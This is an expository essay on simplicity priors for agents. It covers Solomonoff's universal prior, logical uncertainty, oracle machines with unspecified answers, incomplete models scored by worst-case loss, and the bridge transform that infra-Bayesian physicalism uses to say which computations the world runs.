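# Simplicity priors over computations: replacing Turing machines with oracle machines

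## The universal prior, oracle machines and logical uncertainty

A simplicity prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence is in, with higher probabilities for hypotheses that have shorter descriptions. The best known is Ray Solomonoff's, from 1964, which treats every computer program as a hypothesis about a stream of observations and gives shorter programs more weight. This leaves open what prior an agent should have if its hypotheses are about which programs the world runs.

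The question of which prior to use arises in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel let each hypothesis cover computations and physical states together, and derive from it which computations the physical universe executes. They did not define a prior over such hypotheses. In April 2022 Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, that it should be a simplicity prior, and that one could build it by replacing the Turing machines in Solomonoff's construction with oracle machines. An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can query an outside source and use the answers. In Kosoy's version the oracle is "the source of Knightian uncertainty", meaning uncertainty with no probabilities attached. The proposal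 takes up about a sentence of the interview, with a pointer to an older post.

### The universal prior

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines what the head does next. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare it to an ordinary computer whose memory can be extended whenever it runs short. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can simulate any other Turing machine when given a description of it. If we choose one of these and call it U, a program is a string of bits that U reads as instructions, and the complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest program that makes U produce it. A thousand nines in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a thousand random digits have high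 complexity because the program has to contain the digits. A different choice of U changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that makes one universal machine simulate the other.

The programs have to be prefix-free, which means that no program is the beginning of another. Putting each program's length in front of it ensures this, as long as the length is encoded so that the reader can tell where it ends. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* starts with a run of ones followed by a zero. The ones give the number of digits in the program's length, the next digits give the length itself, and the program follows.

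The condition that no program is the beginning of another keeps the total prior weight from exceeding one. If a fair coin is flipped endlessly to generate a string of bits, the probability that the string begins with a particular program p is 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the program's length in bits. Under the condition, the string can begin with at most one program, so these probabilities add up to at most one. This is Kraft's inequality, which allows the numbers 2^(−|p|) to serve as prior weights. If every string of bits counted as a program, there would be 2^n programs of length n, so each length would contribute a total weight of one and the sum would be infinite.

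A program predicts a stream of bits, and if it can flip coins, it assigns probabilities to different streams. Let ν(x) be the probability that the stream begins with the finite string x. If the program never stops printing, either a 0 or a 1 must follow x, so ν(x) = ν(x0) + ν(x1). An assignment of probabilities with this property that gives the empty string probability one is a probability measure.

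However, programs can stop printing. For example, a program might flip one fair coin, then print 1s forever on heads, or print a single 1 and nothing more on tails, while still running. Its output always begins with 1, so ν(1) = 1. It begins with 11 only on heads, so ν(11) = 1/2, and it never begins with 10, so ν(10) = 0. These last two values sum to 1/2 rather than 1 because on tails there is no second bit. An assignment that may lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. It only has to satisfy ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1) and assign at most 1 to the empty string.

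There is no mechanical way to discard the programs that stop producing output and keep only true probability measures. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the obstacle to an argument that Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence it never learns by computing its probabilities for the next bit at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives no more than one half. This sequence is computable, so no computable predictor eventually learns every computable sequence. It follows that no mechanical list of all the computable probability measures exists, because a weighted mixture of the measures on it would be a computable predictor that learned whatever any of them could predict, and therefore every computable sequence.

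If programs that stop printing are included, all programs can be listed mechanically. The trick of choosing the unlikely bit then no longer works in general, because it relies on a probability that may never arrive. The list yields the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures, whose values a program can approximate from below. Its estimates never decrease, but there is no way to tell from the program's output how far the current estimate is below the true value.

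Interpretations of the missing probability mass differ. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* likens it to the possibility that the universe ends at any moment. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity and finds this interpretation strained, because if bit sequences can encode any prediction problem, they could also encode the end of the universe without any missing probability. Only the formal role matters here.

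The universal prior gives each ν in the class the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν. The predictor that results is the mixture

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x),

with the sum running over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) has a slightly different bookkeeping, in which the weight goes by the complexity of a semimeasure's number in a fixed list, and a semimeasure that occurs in the list more than once collects the weights of all its occurrences. Nothing below turns on the difference.

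The universal prior can also be defined as the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when its input is a sequence of coin flips. A program p turns up by chance with probability 2^(−|p|), so short programs are more likely than long ones, and the preference for simplicity does not have to be added separately. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

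The mixture ξ is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it belongs to the class it mixes. Its forecasts for the next bit are harder to compute because, as Sterkenburg explains, a program's estimates of them eventually converge but may rise or fall before they do. The mixture therefore cannot be run, but it serves as a standard for what a predictor with unlimited computing power could achieve.

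### What the prior guarantees

Every term in the sum for ξ(x) is zero or positive, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x), for every ν in the class and every string x.

This property is called dominance. However long x is, ξ assigns it at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ν assigns it, and the fraction depends only on the complexity of ν.

Dominance becomes a statement about prediction once there is a way of scoring forecasts. The usual one here is logarithmic loss, under which a predictor that gave probability q to the bit that actually came pays −log₂ q. A forecast of one half costs one bit, a forecast of one quarter costs two, and certainty costs nothing if it was right. Over a whole sequence the losses add up. The probabilities behind them multiply, and their product is the probability of the whole sequence, so the total loss of ν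 on x is L_ν(x) = −log₂ ν(x). (This takes ν to start with its full mass of one. If ξ starts with less, that only lowers the sum of its losses.) Subtracting one total from the other gives

L_ξ(x) − L_ν(x) = log₂ (ν(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ K(ν).

In words, ξ does worse than ν over the entire sequence by at most the length in bits of ν's shortest description. This bound holds for any sequence, even an uncomputable one, and whether or not ν is true. If the sequence is drawn from a computable probability measure, the forecasts of ξ also converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

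A predictor can give every string nonzero probability and still have no guarantee of this kind. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives the example of a machine that copies coin flips to its output, and so gives every string of n bits probability 2^(−n). On a run of n zeros, this machine loses n bits while a program that prints only zeros loses none, so the gap grows without limit as n increases. The loss of ξ on the same run never exceeds the length of the zero-printing program.

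The prior favours simpler hypotheses by an amount that depends on the difference in program length. Suppose the shortest program for hypothesis A is 10 bits long and the shortest for hypothesis B is 20. (Realistic programs are longer, but only the difference matters.) Their weights are 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, and 2^(−20), or 1/1,048,576, so the initial odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of A. By Bayes' theorem, each observation multiplies these odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. Suppose that under A the bits are tosses of a fair coin, while B predicts each bit with certainty and is always right. Each observation then has probability one half under A and one under B, so it doubles the odds for B, which amounts to one bit of evidence. After ten observations the odds are even, and after twenty they are 1,024 to 1 in favour of B.

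If B's predictions are weaker, it needs more observations to make up for its extra length. Suppose B gives a certain value probability 3/4 at each position, and this value does occur three times in four. Each observation then provides about 0.19 bits of evidence for B on average, so B needs about 53 observations to offset its ten extra bits. In both cases, the evidence needed is ten bits. On any sequence, the total log loss of ξ is at most 20 bits more than that of a predictor that used B from the start.

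### Logical uncertainty

All of this is about learning from observations, but an agent can also be uncertain about a program's output when it has the program's full text. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the difference using a computer with an input wire and an output wire. You know which algorithm the computer runs, but not what it will output. You might be unsure because the input depends on a coin toss you did not see, or because the algorithm computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even or odd and you have not worked it out.

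You have to look at the coin to learn how it fell, so your uncertainty about it is empirical. Your uncertainty about the digit of π is logical, because with enough calculation you could find the digit without observing the outside world. Most real situations involve both kinds of uncertainty.

Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, because B holds in every case in which A does. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is even, and let B be the statement that it is. Then B follows from the rules of arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Since 1 + 1 = 2 has probability one, B must have probability one too. By the same argument, every theorem has probability one, however long its shortest proof, and its negation has probability zero. An agent that obeys this rule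 therefore cannot assign probability one half to the digit being even. Garrabrant and colleagues credit I. J. Good with recognizing this problem in 1950.

One response is to apply the rule only once the agent has proved that A implies B. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this leaves open what probability B should have until then. A program also could not follow the rule throughout a sufficiently rich theory because, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), no computable probability distribution is consistent with such a theory.

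Solomonoff's construction inherits this limitation. The value of ξ(x) depends on what every program prints, so an agent that reasons with ξ must in effect already know every program's output. Garrabrant and colleagues accordingly describe it as a theory of good reasoning for a logically omniscient agent. This idealisation is convenient for predicting a stream of observations, but much less so for an agent that wonders which programs the world runs. Kosoy's informal test, as she put it to Filan, is that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. An agent that is certain of every output can't apply this test, because it lacks hypotheses on which a program might output 0 and might output 1.

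### Oracle machines

Alan Turing introduced oracle machines in 1939, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. He supposed "some unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems; a kind of oracle", and added only that the oracle could not itself be a machine. These problems amount to asking whether a given Turing machine will go on printing digits forever. An oracle machine follows a table of rules like an ordinary Turing machine, except that when it enters a special state, the oracle determines its next state according to whether the statement marked on its tape is true.

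The modern definition drops the restriction to one kind of question. An oracle is any set O of whole numbers. At any point, the machine may write down a number n and receive, in a single step, the answer to whether n is in O. The program is still a finite string of bits, and its length does not include the oracle's infinitely many answers. This matters for a prior based on program length, because one short program can now behave in infinitely many ways, depending on the oracle. For example, a very short program can go through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, query the oracle about each, and print 1 for yes and 0 for no. For any infinite sequence of bits, there is an oracle with which this program prints that sequence.

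What such a program amounts to as a hypothesis therefore depends on where the answers come from. The literature contains three quite different arrangements.

In one, the oracle is a fixed source of true answers. The standard example is the halting oracle, which determines whether any given program ever halts. No Turing machine can compute all these answers, but they are definite, so the short program above prints one definite sequence when it uses them. Machines with a halting oracle can compute more than ordinary ones, but they cannot decide which machines of their own kind halt. Turing proved a similar limit for the original oracle machines, showing that none can decide, for every machine of its own kind, whether that machine goes on printing for ever.

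Another kind of oracle, the reflective oracle, must give answers consistent with the behaviour of the machines that consult it. It was first described in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). It answers questions of the form "is the probability that machine M returns 1 greater than ...", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle may answer at random in borderline cases, where a definite answer could make itself false. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that one cannot use a reflective oracle to decide halting, because the randomness removes too much information.

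The remaining option is to leave the oracle's answers unspecified, so that O may be any set. This differs from using a random oracle. If the oracle answered like a fair coin, the short program would be the hypothesis that every string of n bits has probability 2^(−n), and a long run of zeros would be strong evidence against it. With the answers unspecified, the program assigns no probabilities, and no sequence is evidence against it. If the program is changed to print each answer three times, it becomes the hypothesis that the bits come in identical triples, without specifying whether any given triple is 000 or 111, or how often each occurs.

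Kosoy's proposal uses an oracle of this open sort. In the older post, *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage*, the oracle's answers are "Knightian coin flips", and a program qualifies only if it halts with probability one whatever the answers are. Turing left open how his oracle came by its answers, which were always true, whereas Kosoy leaves the answers themselves unspecified. They can stand for the unknown output of a program as readily as for an unknown fact of physics. Each way of filling them in turns the program into an ordinary probabilistic hypothesis. The program by itself corresponds to the whole family of these hypotheses, without assigning probabilities to them.

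## Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

An agent may know a rule that predicts part of what it observes but have no information about the rest. Suppose that every even-numbered bit in a stream repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits may follow any pattern or none. Such a stream might begin 00 11 11 00 11. An agent that knows the rule can predict the even-numbered bits perfectly, but the rule doesn't help it predict the odd-numbered ones.

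Practical tasks can have the same structure. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) describes a predictor that sees images of characters, each followed by the character's code, and has to predict the codes. A simple rule may map each image to its code even if no computable process determines which images appear.

The universal prior's guarantees do not cover these cases. Its forecasts converge to the true probabilities when a computable distribution generates the whole stream, but the odd bits here may be uncomputable. The bound on log loss holds for every stream, but it limits only the total loss. Let ν be the predictor that assigns probability 1/2 to each value of an odd bit and probability 1 to each even bit repeating the bit before it. After n pairs, ν's total loss is n bits, all from odd positions, so ξ's is at most n + K(ν). If ξ predicts the odd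 bits better than coin tossing would, it can keep incurring loss on the even bits without exceeding the bound.

### The universal prior and the even bits

Marcus Hutter listed the even-bit rule among the unsolved questions in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) and remarked that every child would quickly spot the pattern. Two years later, Lattimore and colleagues proved that the coin-flip version of the universal prior, written M, can fail to learn it.

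The counterexample uses M's own forecasts to choose the odd bits. It first needs a string z for which M(z0) and M(z1) are both very small. For a fixed whole number n, a program starts with z empty and computes better and better estimates of M from below. As soon as its estimate of M(z0) or M(z1) exceeds 2^(−n), it adds the opposite bit to z and waits again. Each added bit excludes a continuation with probability above 2^(−n), so M(z) drops by more than 2^(−n), which can happen fewer than 2^n times. After the last addition, M(z0) and M(z1) are both at most 2^(−n), and the program waits forever.

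M gives z itself a much higher probability, because a short program prints it. The procedure needs only the number n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits, so M(z) is at least 1/n², up to a constant factor. The probability that any bit follows z is therefore at most about n² × 2^(1−n). For n = 50, if we ignore the constant, this is about four in a trillion. Nearly all of M(z) comes from programs that print nothing after z, including the one that constructed z and is still waiting.

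Lattimore and colleagues then join infinitely many such strings, choosing each so that the preceding bits cannot cancel the effect. They write every bit twice, which makes the sequence follow the even-bit rule. Any program that prints the original sequence up to some point and then stops has a counterpart that prints the doubled sequence and stops just before an even bit. The counterpart is longer by a fixed number of bits, so its weight in M is smaller by only a constant factor. At infinitely many even bits, M's probabilities for the two possible values therefore sum to less than one by at least a fixed amount, and its probability for the correct value does not converge to one.

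The failure is narrow. M's probability for the correct even bit never falls below a positive constant, and Solomonoff's normalization removes the problem by dividing M(x0) and M(x1) by their sum, so that the forecasts for the next bit always add up to one. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalized predictor learns every rule of this kind, where a rule is any program that halts on every history and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the program makes infinitely many predictions along a stream and all of them are right, the normalized probability of the correct bit converges to one at the positions where it predicts.

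The proof cuts off each program in the mixture at its first violation of the rule, which is possible because the rule is computable. Each shortened program prints one finite string and stops. Along any infinite sequence, the weight of programs that print exactly the string so far and stop becomes negligible compared with the weight of all programs whose output begins with that string. The wrong bit's share of the probability therefore goes to zero.

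This result gives no rate of convergence and covers only deterministic rules. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the normalized predictor also learns probabilistic rules, such as "each even bit repeats with probability 0.9". *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that a predictor that uses a reflective oracle does learn such rules.

A predictor that gives a single probability for each bit can thus learn the even-bit rule. But it also gives probabilities for the odd bits, and those have no guarantee. An agent can't tell from the forecasts which probabilities it can rely on, and this matters once it risks something on them.

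### Sets of distributions

The rule "every even bit repeats" is compatible with many probability distributions. One makes the odd bits fair coin tosses, another makes them all 1, and others generate them in ways that no program could compute. A hypothesis that expresses only this rule has to be the set of all distributions compatible with it. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) calls such a set an incomplete model.

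The set has to be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. The even-bit set is convex because if two distributions give probability one to every repetition, so does any average of them. A model can also restrict probabilities without fixing them. In Kosoy's example, a sensor has three possible readings, and each has probability at least 0.1 at every step. This model describes any process seen through a sensor that outputs a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

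In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Kosoy objected to the Bayesian approach of replacing the set with an average over its members, because an average is a single distribution and makes definite predictions about the bits that the set was meant to leave unspecified. A long run of 1s at odd positions could therefore be evidence against the average, as it would be against a random oracle, but never against the even-bit rule.

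Kosoy and Appel use ultradistributions, which are slightly more general than sets of probability distributions. Let X be a finite set of outcomes. A contribution θ on X assigns each outcome x a number θ(x) ≥ 0, and these numbers sum to at most one. If they sum to exactly one, θ is a probability distribution. An ultradistribution Θ is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains at least one probability distribution. If Θ contains a contribution θ, it also contains every contribution that does not exceed θ at any outcome.

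Suppose an action leads to the loss f(x) if the outcome is x. The expected loss under a single contribution is θ(f) = Σ θ(x) f(x), and the worst-case expected loss is

Θ(f) = max θ(f), with θ ranging over Θ.

The agent chooses the action that minimizes this number. Missing mass adds nothing to the sum, so it has the same effect as an outcome with zero loss. Kosoy and Appel could equally have used utilities and taken a minimum, and they describe the choice as purely notational.

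Contributions with a total below one are useful when the agent learns something. Kosoy explained on AXRP that an agent with a set of ordinary distributions might update each of them on an observation and then take the worst case again. This can make it abandon the plan that looked best beforehand, because that plan hedged against possibilities that the observation has ruled out. A measure that need not add up to one can record how probable the observation was. The general theory also adds a constant that tracks what was at stake in the cases that the observation ruled out.

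For the first two bits of the example stream, X consists of 00, 01, 10 and 11. The even-bit rule becomes the ultradistribution of all contributions that give zero to 01 and 10. Suppose the agent bets that the second bit will repeat the first and loses 1 if it does not. Every θ in the set gives this loss an expected value of zero, so Θ(f) = 0. If the agent bets that the first bit will be 0, the distribution that puts all its probability on 11 makes Θ(f) = 1. A bet that the first bit will be 1 also has a worst case of 1. The values for these two bets on the first bit add up to 2, whereas under a single distribution the probabilities of losing them add up to 1.

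Many sets fall between these extremes. As *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) notes, a closed convex set of distributions on two outcomes is an interval of probabilities. Suppose a machine breaks down with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, a breakdown costs 1, and otherwise there is no cost. The corresponding ultradistribution contains all contributions that give at most 0.6 to a breakdown and at most 0.7 to no breakdown. The expected loss is simply the number assigned to a breakdown, so

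Θ(f) = max (0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.6.

The agent would pay up to 0.6 for full insurance, while an agent with the single probability 0.45, the middle of the interval, would pay at most 0.45.

In the account Kosoy gave to AXRP, the agent assigns ordinary prior probabilities to hypotheses that are themselves sets, takes the worst case inside each one, and averages the results. Suppose it gives weight one half to a hypothesis that puts the probability of a breakdown between 0.3 and 0.6, and one half to a hypothesis that puts it at exactly 0.1. Its expected loss without insurance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. Merging the two hypotheses into a single interval, from 0.2 to 0.35, gives the same answer.

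### Learning an incomplete model

An agent that uses incomplete models should be able to learn which of them are true. Kosoy proved in 2017 that this is possible for forecasting. The theorem applies to any countable collection of incomplete models. A forecaster maps each finite history to a probability distribution over the infinite streams that begin with it.

According to the theorem, a single forecaster works for the whole collection. Let μ be the distribution that generates the stream, and let C be any model in the collection that contains μ. With probability one, the distance between the forecast and C goes to zero when C is updated on the history so far. A stream can obey other rules besides the even-bit rule, so several models may contain μ, and the forecasts then approach all of them. This holds even if the unconstrained part of the stream depends on the forecasts, as in the counterexample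 to M.

The distance is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, or earth mover's distance, which measures roughly how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Under an ordinary metric on streams, the theorem would be trivial, because two streams with the same long beginning are close whatever comes later. Kosoy therefore rescales the metric at every step. In the even-bit example, streams that first differ at the next bit are at distance 1, and those that first differ k bits later are at distance 2^(−k).

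For any fixed k, the forecast probability that the two bits in the pair k places ahead will match then converges to one. This is weaker than what a Bayesian gets if the true distribution is in the prior, because the Bayesian's forecasts eventually become reliable for all k at once.

The proof uses the method of logical induction, a theory by Garrabrant and colleagues that treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. Kosoy lets a countable set of gamblers, each with a finite budget, bet against the forecaster. A bet pays the difference between the actual value of some quantity and its expected value under the forecast, so it is fair according to the forecast. A fixed-point theorem shows that at every step there is a forecast at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, so no single gambler can make an unlimited profit.

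Each incomplete model has its own gamblers. When the forecast lies outside a closed convex set, convexity guarantees that a flat surface separates the two. This surface corresponds to a bet with a positive expected payoff under every distribution in the set. In the example, suppose the forecaster keeps giving probability 0.8 to a repetition. A gambler can pay 0.8 for a ticket that returns 1 if the even bit matches, and make 0.2 on every pair. Since the profit has to stay bounded, the price of the ticket must approach 1.

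The theorem does not give a rate of convergence for the forecasts, and Kosoy does not address the computing resources they require. The theorem also treats all models in the collection alike. A simplicity prior would need a language in which some incomplete models have shorter descriptions than others. Programs with an unspecified oracle are one candidate for such a language.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

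The forecasting theorem does not depend on worst-case choice, a separate and more controversial part of the theory. The main objection to worst-case choice is that it is too pessimistic. If the probability of a breakdown lay between 0.01 and 0.6, rather than between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent would still pay up to 0.6 for insurance, because the lower end of the interval does not affect this decision.

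The essay *Knightian uncertainty* adds that the rule is not even consistently cautious. In its example, an agent called Perry faces one of two boxes and plans for the worse one. In that box, Perry must choose between two drawers and takes the one with the higher expected utility, although this drawer loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. Perry assumes the worst about which box it faces but accepts risk on the drawers as any Bayesian would.

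Part of the answer is that the worst case applies only within each hypothesis. A prior can also include a narrower hypothesis under which breakdowns are rare. If experience supports that hypothesis, the agent will stop paying for expensive insurance. This helps only if the prior contains such a hypothesis and the agent can learn it.

The more basic reply is that an agent smaller than its world cannot hold a complete model of it. Kosoy said on AXRP that an agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must be computationally simpler than the agent, which is therefore "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses all describe the whole world is certain from the start that one of these simple descriptions is exactly right, which is false if the world contains the agent itself or others like it.

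False certainty of this kind can cause lasting errors. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* considers a forecaster that assumes a sequence comes from tossing a coin with an unknown bias. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. By the end of each long run, the forecaster gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just come up, but the next run is twice as long and consists entirely of the other side, so the forecasts never settle down. The universal prior would learn this sequence easily, because a short program prints it, but a limited agent faces the same problem with patterns that it lacks the computing power to learn.

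A commenter on that post doubted that the size of hypotheses is what matters. Suppose a learner must work out whether a function returns the size of a network's largest group of mutually connected points or the size of its largest group with no connections at all. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but a learner that can choose its own test cases can tell them apart by submitting one network in which every point is connected to every other. Someone replied that such cases are contrived, and that it seemed extremely implausible that people could write down a class of hypotheses that an agent could feasibly learn and that contained an exact description of the real universe. A similar reply beneath Kosoy and Appel's post treats the point as true by definition for an agent that regards itself as part of the universe.

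This is a good argument for using sets of distributions, but it does not show that an agent should choose by the worst member of the set. The reason to do so is that it gives a guarantee. If the true distribution is in Θ, the agent's expected loss is at most Θ(f), and no smaller bound holds for every member. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example in which this guarantee protects the agent. A powerful predictor called Omega asks a bettor one of two yes-or-no questions. The bettor wins $1.10 for a correct answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and may decline to bet. The answer to each question is yes with probability one half.

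Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice of question is unrelated to whether he is right, so he expects to make 5 cents on each bet and accepts. But Omega picks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. If the answers are independent, Bob is right about both only a quarter of the time, and he loses 47.5 cents per round on average. Ingrid's hypothesis doesn't specify how Omega chooses. Under some distribution in her set, any bet loses money on average, so she declines and loses nothing. If Omega had picked the questions at random, Bob would have made an average of 5 cents per round, and Ingrid would have missed that gain by declining.

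*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points to another defence of the worst-case rule, which derives it from axioms about rational preferences. But the standard axioms include an aversion to unknown odds, so anyone who thinks this aversion is a mistake can reject them.

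## How a hypothesis says which computations run

Infra-Bayesian physicalism uses an ultradistribution to express a joint belief about what programs output and what the physical world is like.

Let R be a finite set of programs and Σ a finite set of possible outputs. A computational universe is a table y that lists one output y(r) for every program r in R, and Γ = Σ^R is the set of all such tables. Ten programs that each output 0 or 1 give 2^10 = 1,024 tables. If all ten programs halt, exactly one table is correct, but an agent that has not run the programs cannot tell which.

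The physical part of a hypothesis is a set Φ of physical states, each best thought of as a complete history. If the world were a grid of cells that change colour by a fixed rule, a state would give the colour of every cell at every time step. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one may describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of tennis balls. Kosoy and Appel keep all these sets finite for simplicity.

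A physicalist hypothesis is an ultradistribution Θ on Γ × Φ, the set of pairs (y, x) of a table and a physical state. Using pairs allows a hypothesis to link outputs to physics. Suppose a computer is about to display the output of r. The agent knows neither the output nor the digit that will appear, but it knows that they will match, so no contribution in Θ gives mass to a pair in which they differ. Kosoy told Filan that the theory would not work without such links, because they determine which programs are running.

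Every table in Γ lists outputs even for programs that never halt, because no mechanical procedure could remove all such programs in advance. Kosoy replied to Filan that these made-up outputs do no harm, because the agent never gets any evidence about them and so remains uncertain. One can read each entry as a conditional: if this program halts, this is its output.

### When the world runs a program

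Kosoy's informal test is whether a different output of r would make the physical world look different. To apply it, the agent compares two parts of its hypothesis. The contributions in Θ that give no mass to tables in which r outputs 1 describe the world as it would be if r output 0. Those that give no mass to tables in which r outputs 0 describe the world as it would be if r output 1. If the two parts have no physical state in common, the world certainly runs r. If they look the same, nothing in the physical state depends on r, and the agent has no reason to think that r runs. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap sets an upper limit on the probability that r does not run.

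This test is easy to pass. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025), which presents a later version of the theory, describes what a world would have to be like if it did not compute 7 × 9. In such a world, nobody could ever enter the problem into a working calculator, solve it in their head, or arrange 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

Some philosophical accounts of computation are stricter. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a system implements a computation only if its causal structure, suitably translated and simplified, mirrors that of the computation. A floor with seven rows of nine tiles has 63 tiles, which is the answer to 7 × 9, but it need not carry out the steps of any multiplication method. Kosoy's test does not check for such steps unless R contains separate programs that output them.

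To describe which programs run, Kosoy and Appel use a set α of the tables that the physical state does not rule out. A yes or no for each program would not be enough, because a physical state can also depend on how the outputs of several programs are related. The state encodes a fact about programs if the fact holds in every table in α. In particular, the world runs r if every table in α lists the same output for r. The state encodes nothing about programs if α is all of Γ, and it encodes every output if α contains only one table. With a smaller α, the state encodes more about programs, and more of them may run.

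### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis Θ about pairs (y, x) and returns beliefs about triples (y, α, x). Its result, Br(Θ), is the set of all contributions θ on such triples that meet these conditions:

- Membership: θ(y, α, x) is greater than zero only if y is in α.
- Substitution: for every function s from Γ to Γ, Θ contains the contribution η_s given by

η_s(y′, x) = Σ θ(y, α, x),

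with the sum running over all y and α such that s(y) = y′ and y′ is in α.

The membership condition requires the correct table to be among those that the physical state leaves open. The substitution condition prevents α from being too large. The function s replaces each table y with a table s(y) and leaves α and the physical state unchanged. If the new table lies outside α, its mass disappears. The remaining mass must be a contribution that Θ allows. So if α leaves a table open, Θ must allow the same physical state to occur with that table, and with enough probability.

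If s leaves every table unchanged, the condition means that ignoring α turns each member of Br(Θ) into a member of Θ. Kosoy and Appel prove that every member of Θ arises in this way. The transform therefore adds beliefs about α without changing any beliefs about outputs and physics. Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by such mathematical properties, rather than by deriving it from the informal test.

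For a first example, let r be a single program with possible outputs 0 and 1, so that Γ = {0, 1}, and let x be the digit on a screen that always shows r's output. Θ contains all contributions with mass only on the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The triple (0, {0, 1}, 0) would mean that the screen shows 0 but r's output is still open. Let θ give this triple probability one, and let s replace 0 with 1. Since 1 is in α, the mass is kept and moves to the pair (1, 0), where r outputs 1 and the screen shows 0. No contribution in Θ has mass on this pair, so θ is not in Br(Θ).

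The triple (0, {0}, 0) passes because the same substitution now leads outside α. All the mass therefore disappears, leaving the contribution that is zero everywhere, which belongs to every ultradistribution. By symmetry, (1, {1}, 1) passes too, and no other triple does. Since α always contains exactly one output, the world certainly runs r.

Now suppose that the screen is unreliable. It shows r's output with probability 3/4 and the opposite digit with probability 1/4. The digits 0 and 1 then have probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 if r outputs 0, and 1/4 and 3/4 if r outputs 1. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities, which here is

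½ (|3/4 − 1/4| + |1/4 − 3/4|) = 1/2.

Kosoy and Appel prove that if the agent knows nothing about such a program's output, the highest probability in Br(Θ) that the program does not run is one minus this distance. In the example, this probability is also 1/2.

Any mass on α = {0, 1} has to be compatible with both outputs, so for each digit it cannot exceed the lower of the digit's two probabilities. That limit is 1/4 for each digit, or 1/2 in total. For example, suppose a fair coin toss determines whether a screen shows r's output or a random digit. The screen shows the right digit with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, as required, but half the time the digit doesn't depend on r. A screen that is always wrong has a distance of 1, so it encodes r's output just as well as one that is always right.

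In the third example, R contains two programs, and the physical state is only the exclusive-or of their outputs, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. If we write the two outputs side by side, Γ = {00, 01, 10, 11}. When the state is 0, Θ excludes the tables 01 and 10, so α cannot contain them. But α can be {00, 11}, since Θ allows both of these tables and replacing them with 01 or 10 leads outside α. The outputs are equal in both tables, so the state encodes that the programs agree. However, each program outputs 0 in one table and 1 in the other, so the state encodes neither output. Kosoy and Appel call this entanglement between computations. If R contained a third program that computes the exclusive-or of the other two, the world would run that program.

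The results in all three examples depend on the agent not knowing the outputs beforehand. If Θ excludes every table in which r outputs 1, α cannot contain such a table either, so r counts as running whatever the physical state is. (For a similar reason, the transform is of little use if Θ is a single probability distribution.) Which programs run therefore seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent that has learned a fact about r is part of the world, so the state of the world encodes that fact. This reply works for facts the agent has learned, but it is less convincing for a hypothesis the agent is only considering, because the world described by that hypothesis need not contain anyone who knows r's output.

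### How the agent finds itself

A physicalist hypothesis describes the world without singling out an agent, so the agent has to work out what it would observe if the hypothesis were true. A Cartesian agent needs a bridge rule to do this, whereas a physicalist agent uses its own source code, which a program can obtain by a standard technique called quining.

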